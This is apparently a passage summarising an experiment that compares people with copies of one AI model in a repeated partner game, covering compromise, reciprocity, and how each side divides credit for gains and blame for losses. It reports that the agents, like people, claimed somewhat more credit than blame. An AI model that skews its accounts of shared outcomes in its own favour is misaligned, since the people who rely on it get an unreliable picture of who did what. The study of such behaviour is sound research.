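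From one round to the next, people also adjusted more when they were far from their partner, and tended to move towards a partner who had just moved towards them. The agents responded to distance only about a fifth as strongly, and the researchers found no statistically detectable reciprocity among them. The average compromise doesn't show this difference, so predictions based on it alone could be badly wrong about what happens when a partner stops cooperating.

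The estimated weight on the partner predicted how closely an agent's choices converged with its partner's. This mostly reflects how well the model fits those choices, because the researchers estimated the weight from them.

The experiment also included a better test, in which the players divided the credit for a gain or the blame for a loss after each round. People claimed more credit than blame, but this bias was smaller in those with a higher weight on their partner (a correlation of −0.25). The agents showed a smaller bias in the same direction. Its correlation with the weight was −0.15, but this shrank to −0.04 and was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners.

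All the agents were copies of one model, so other models may behave differently. In this model, the weight inferred from an agent's choices barely predicts how fairly the agent will share the blame.
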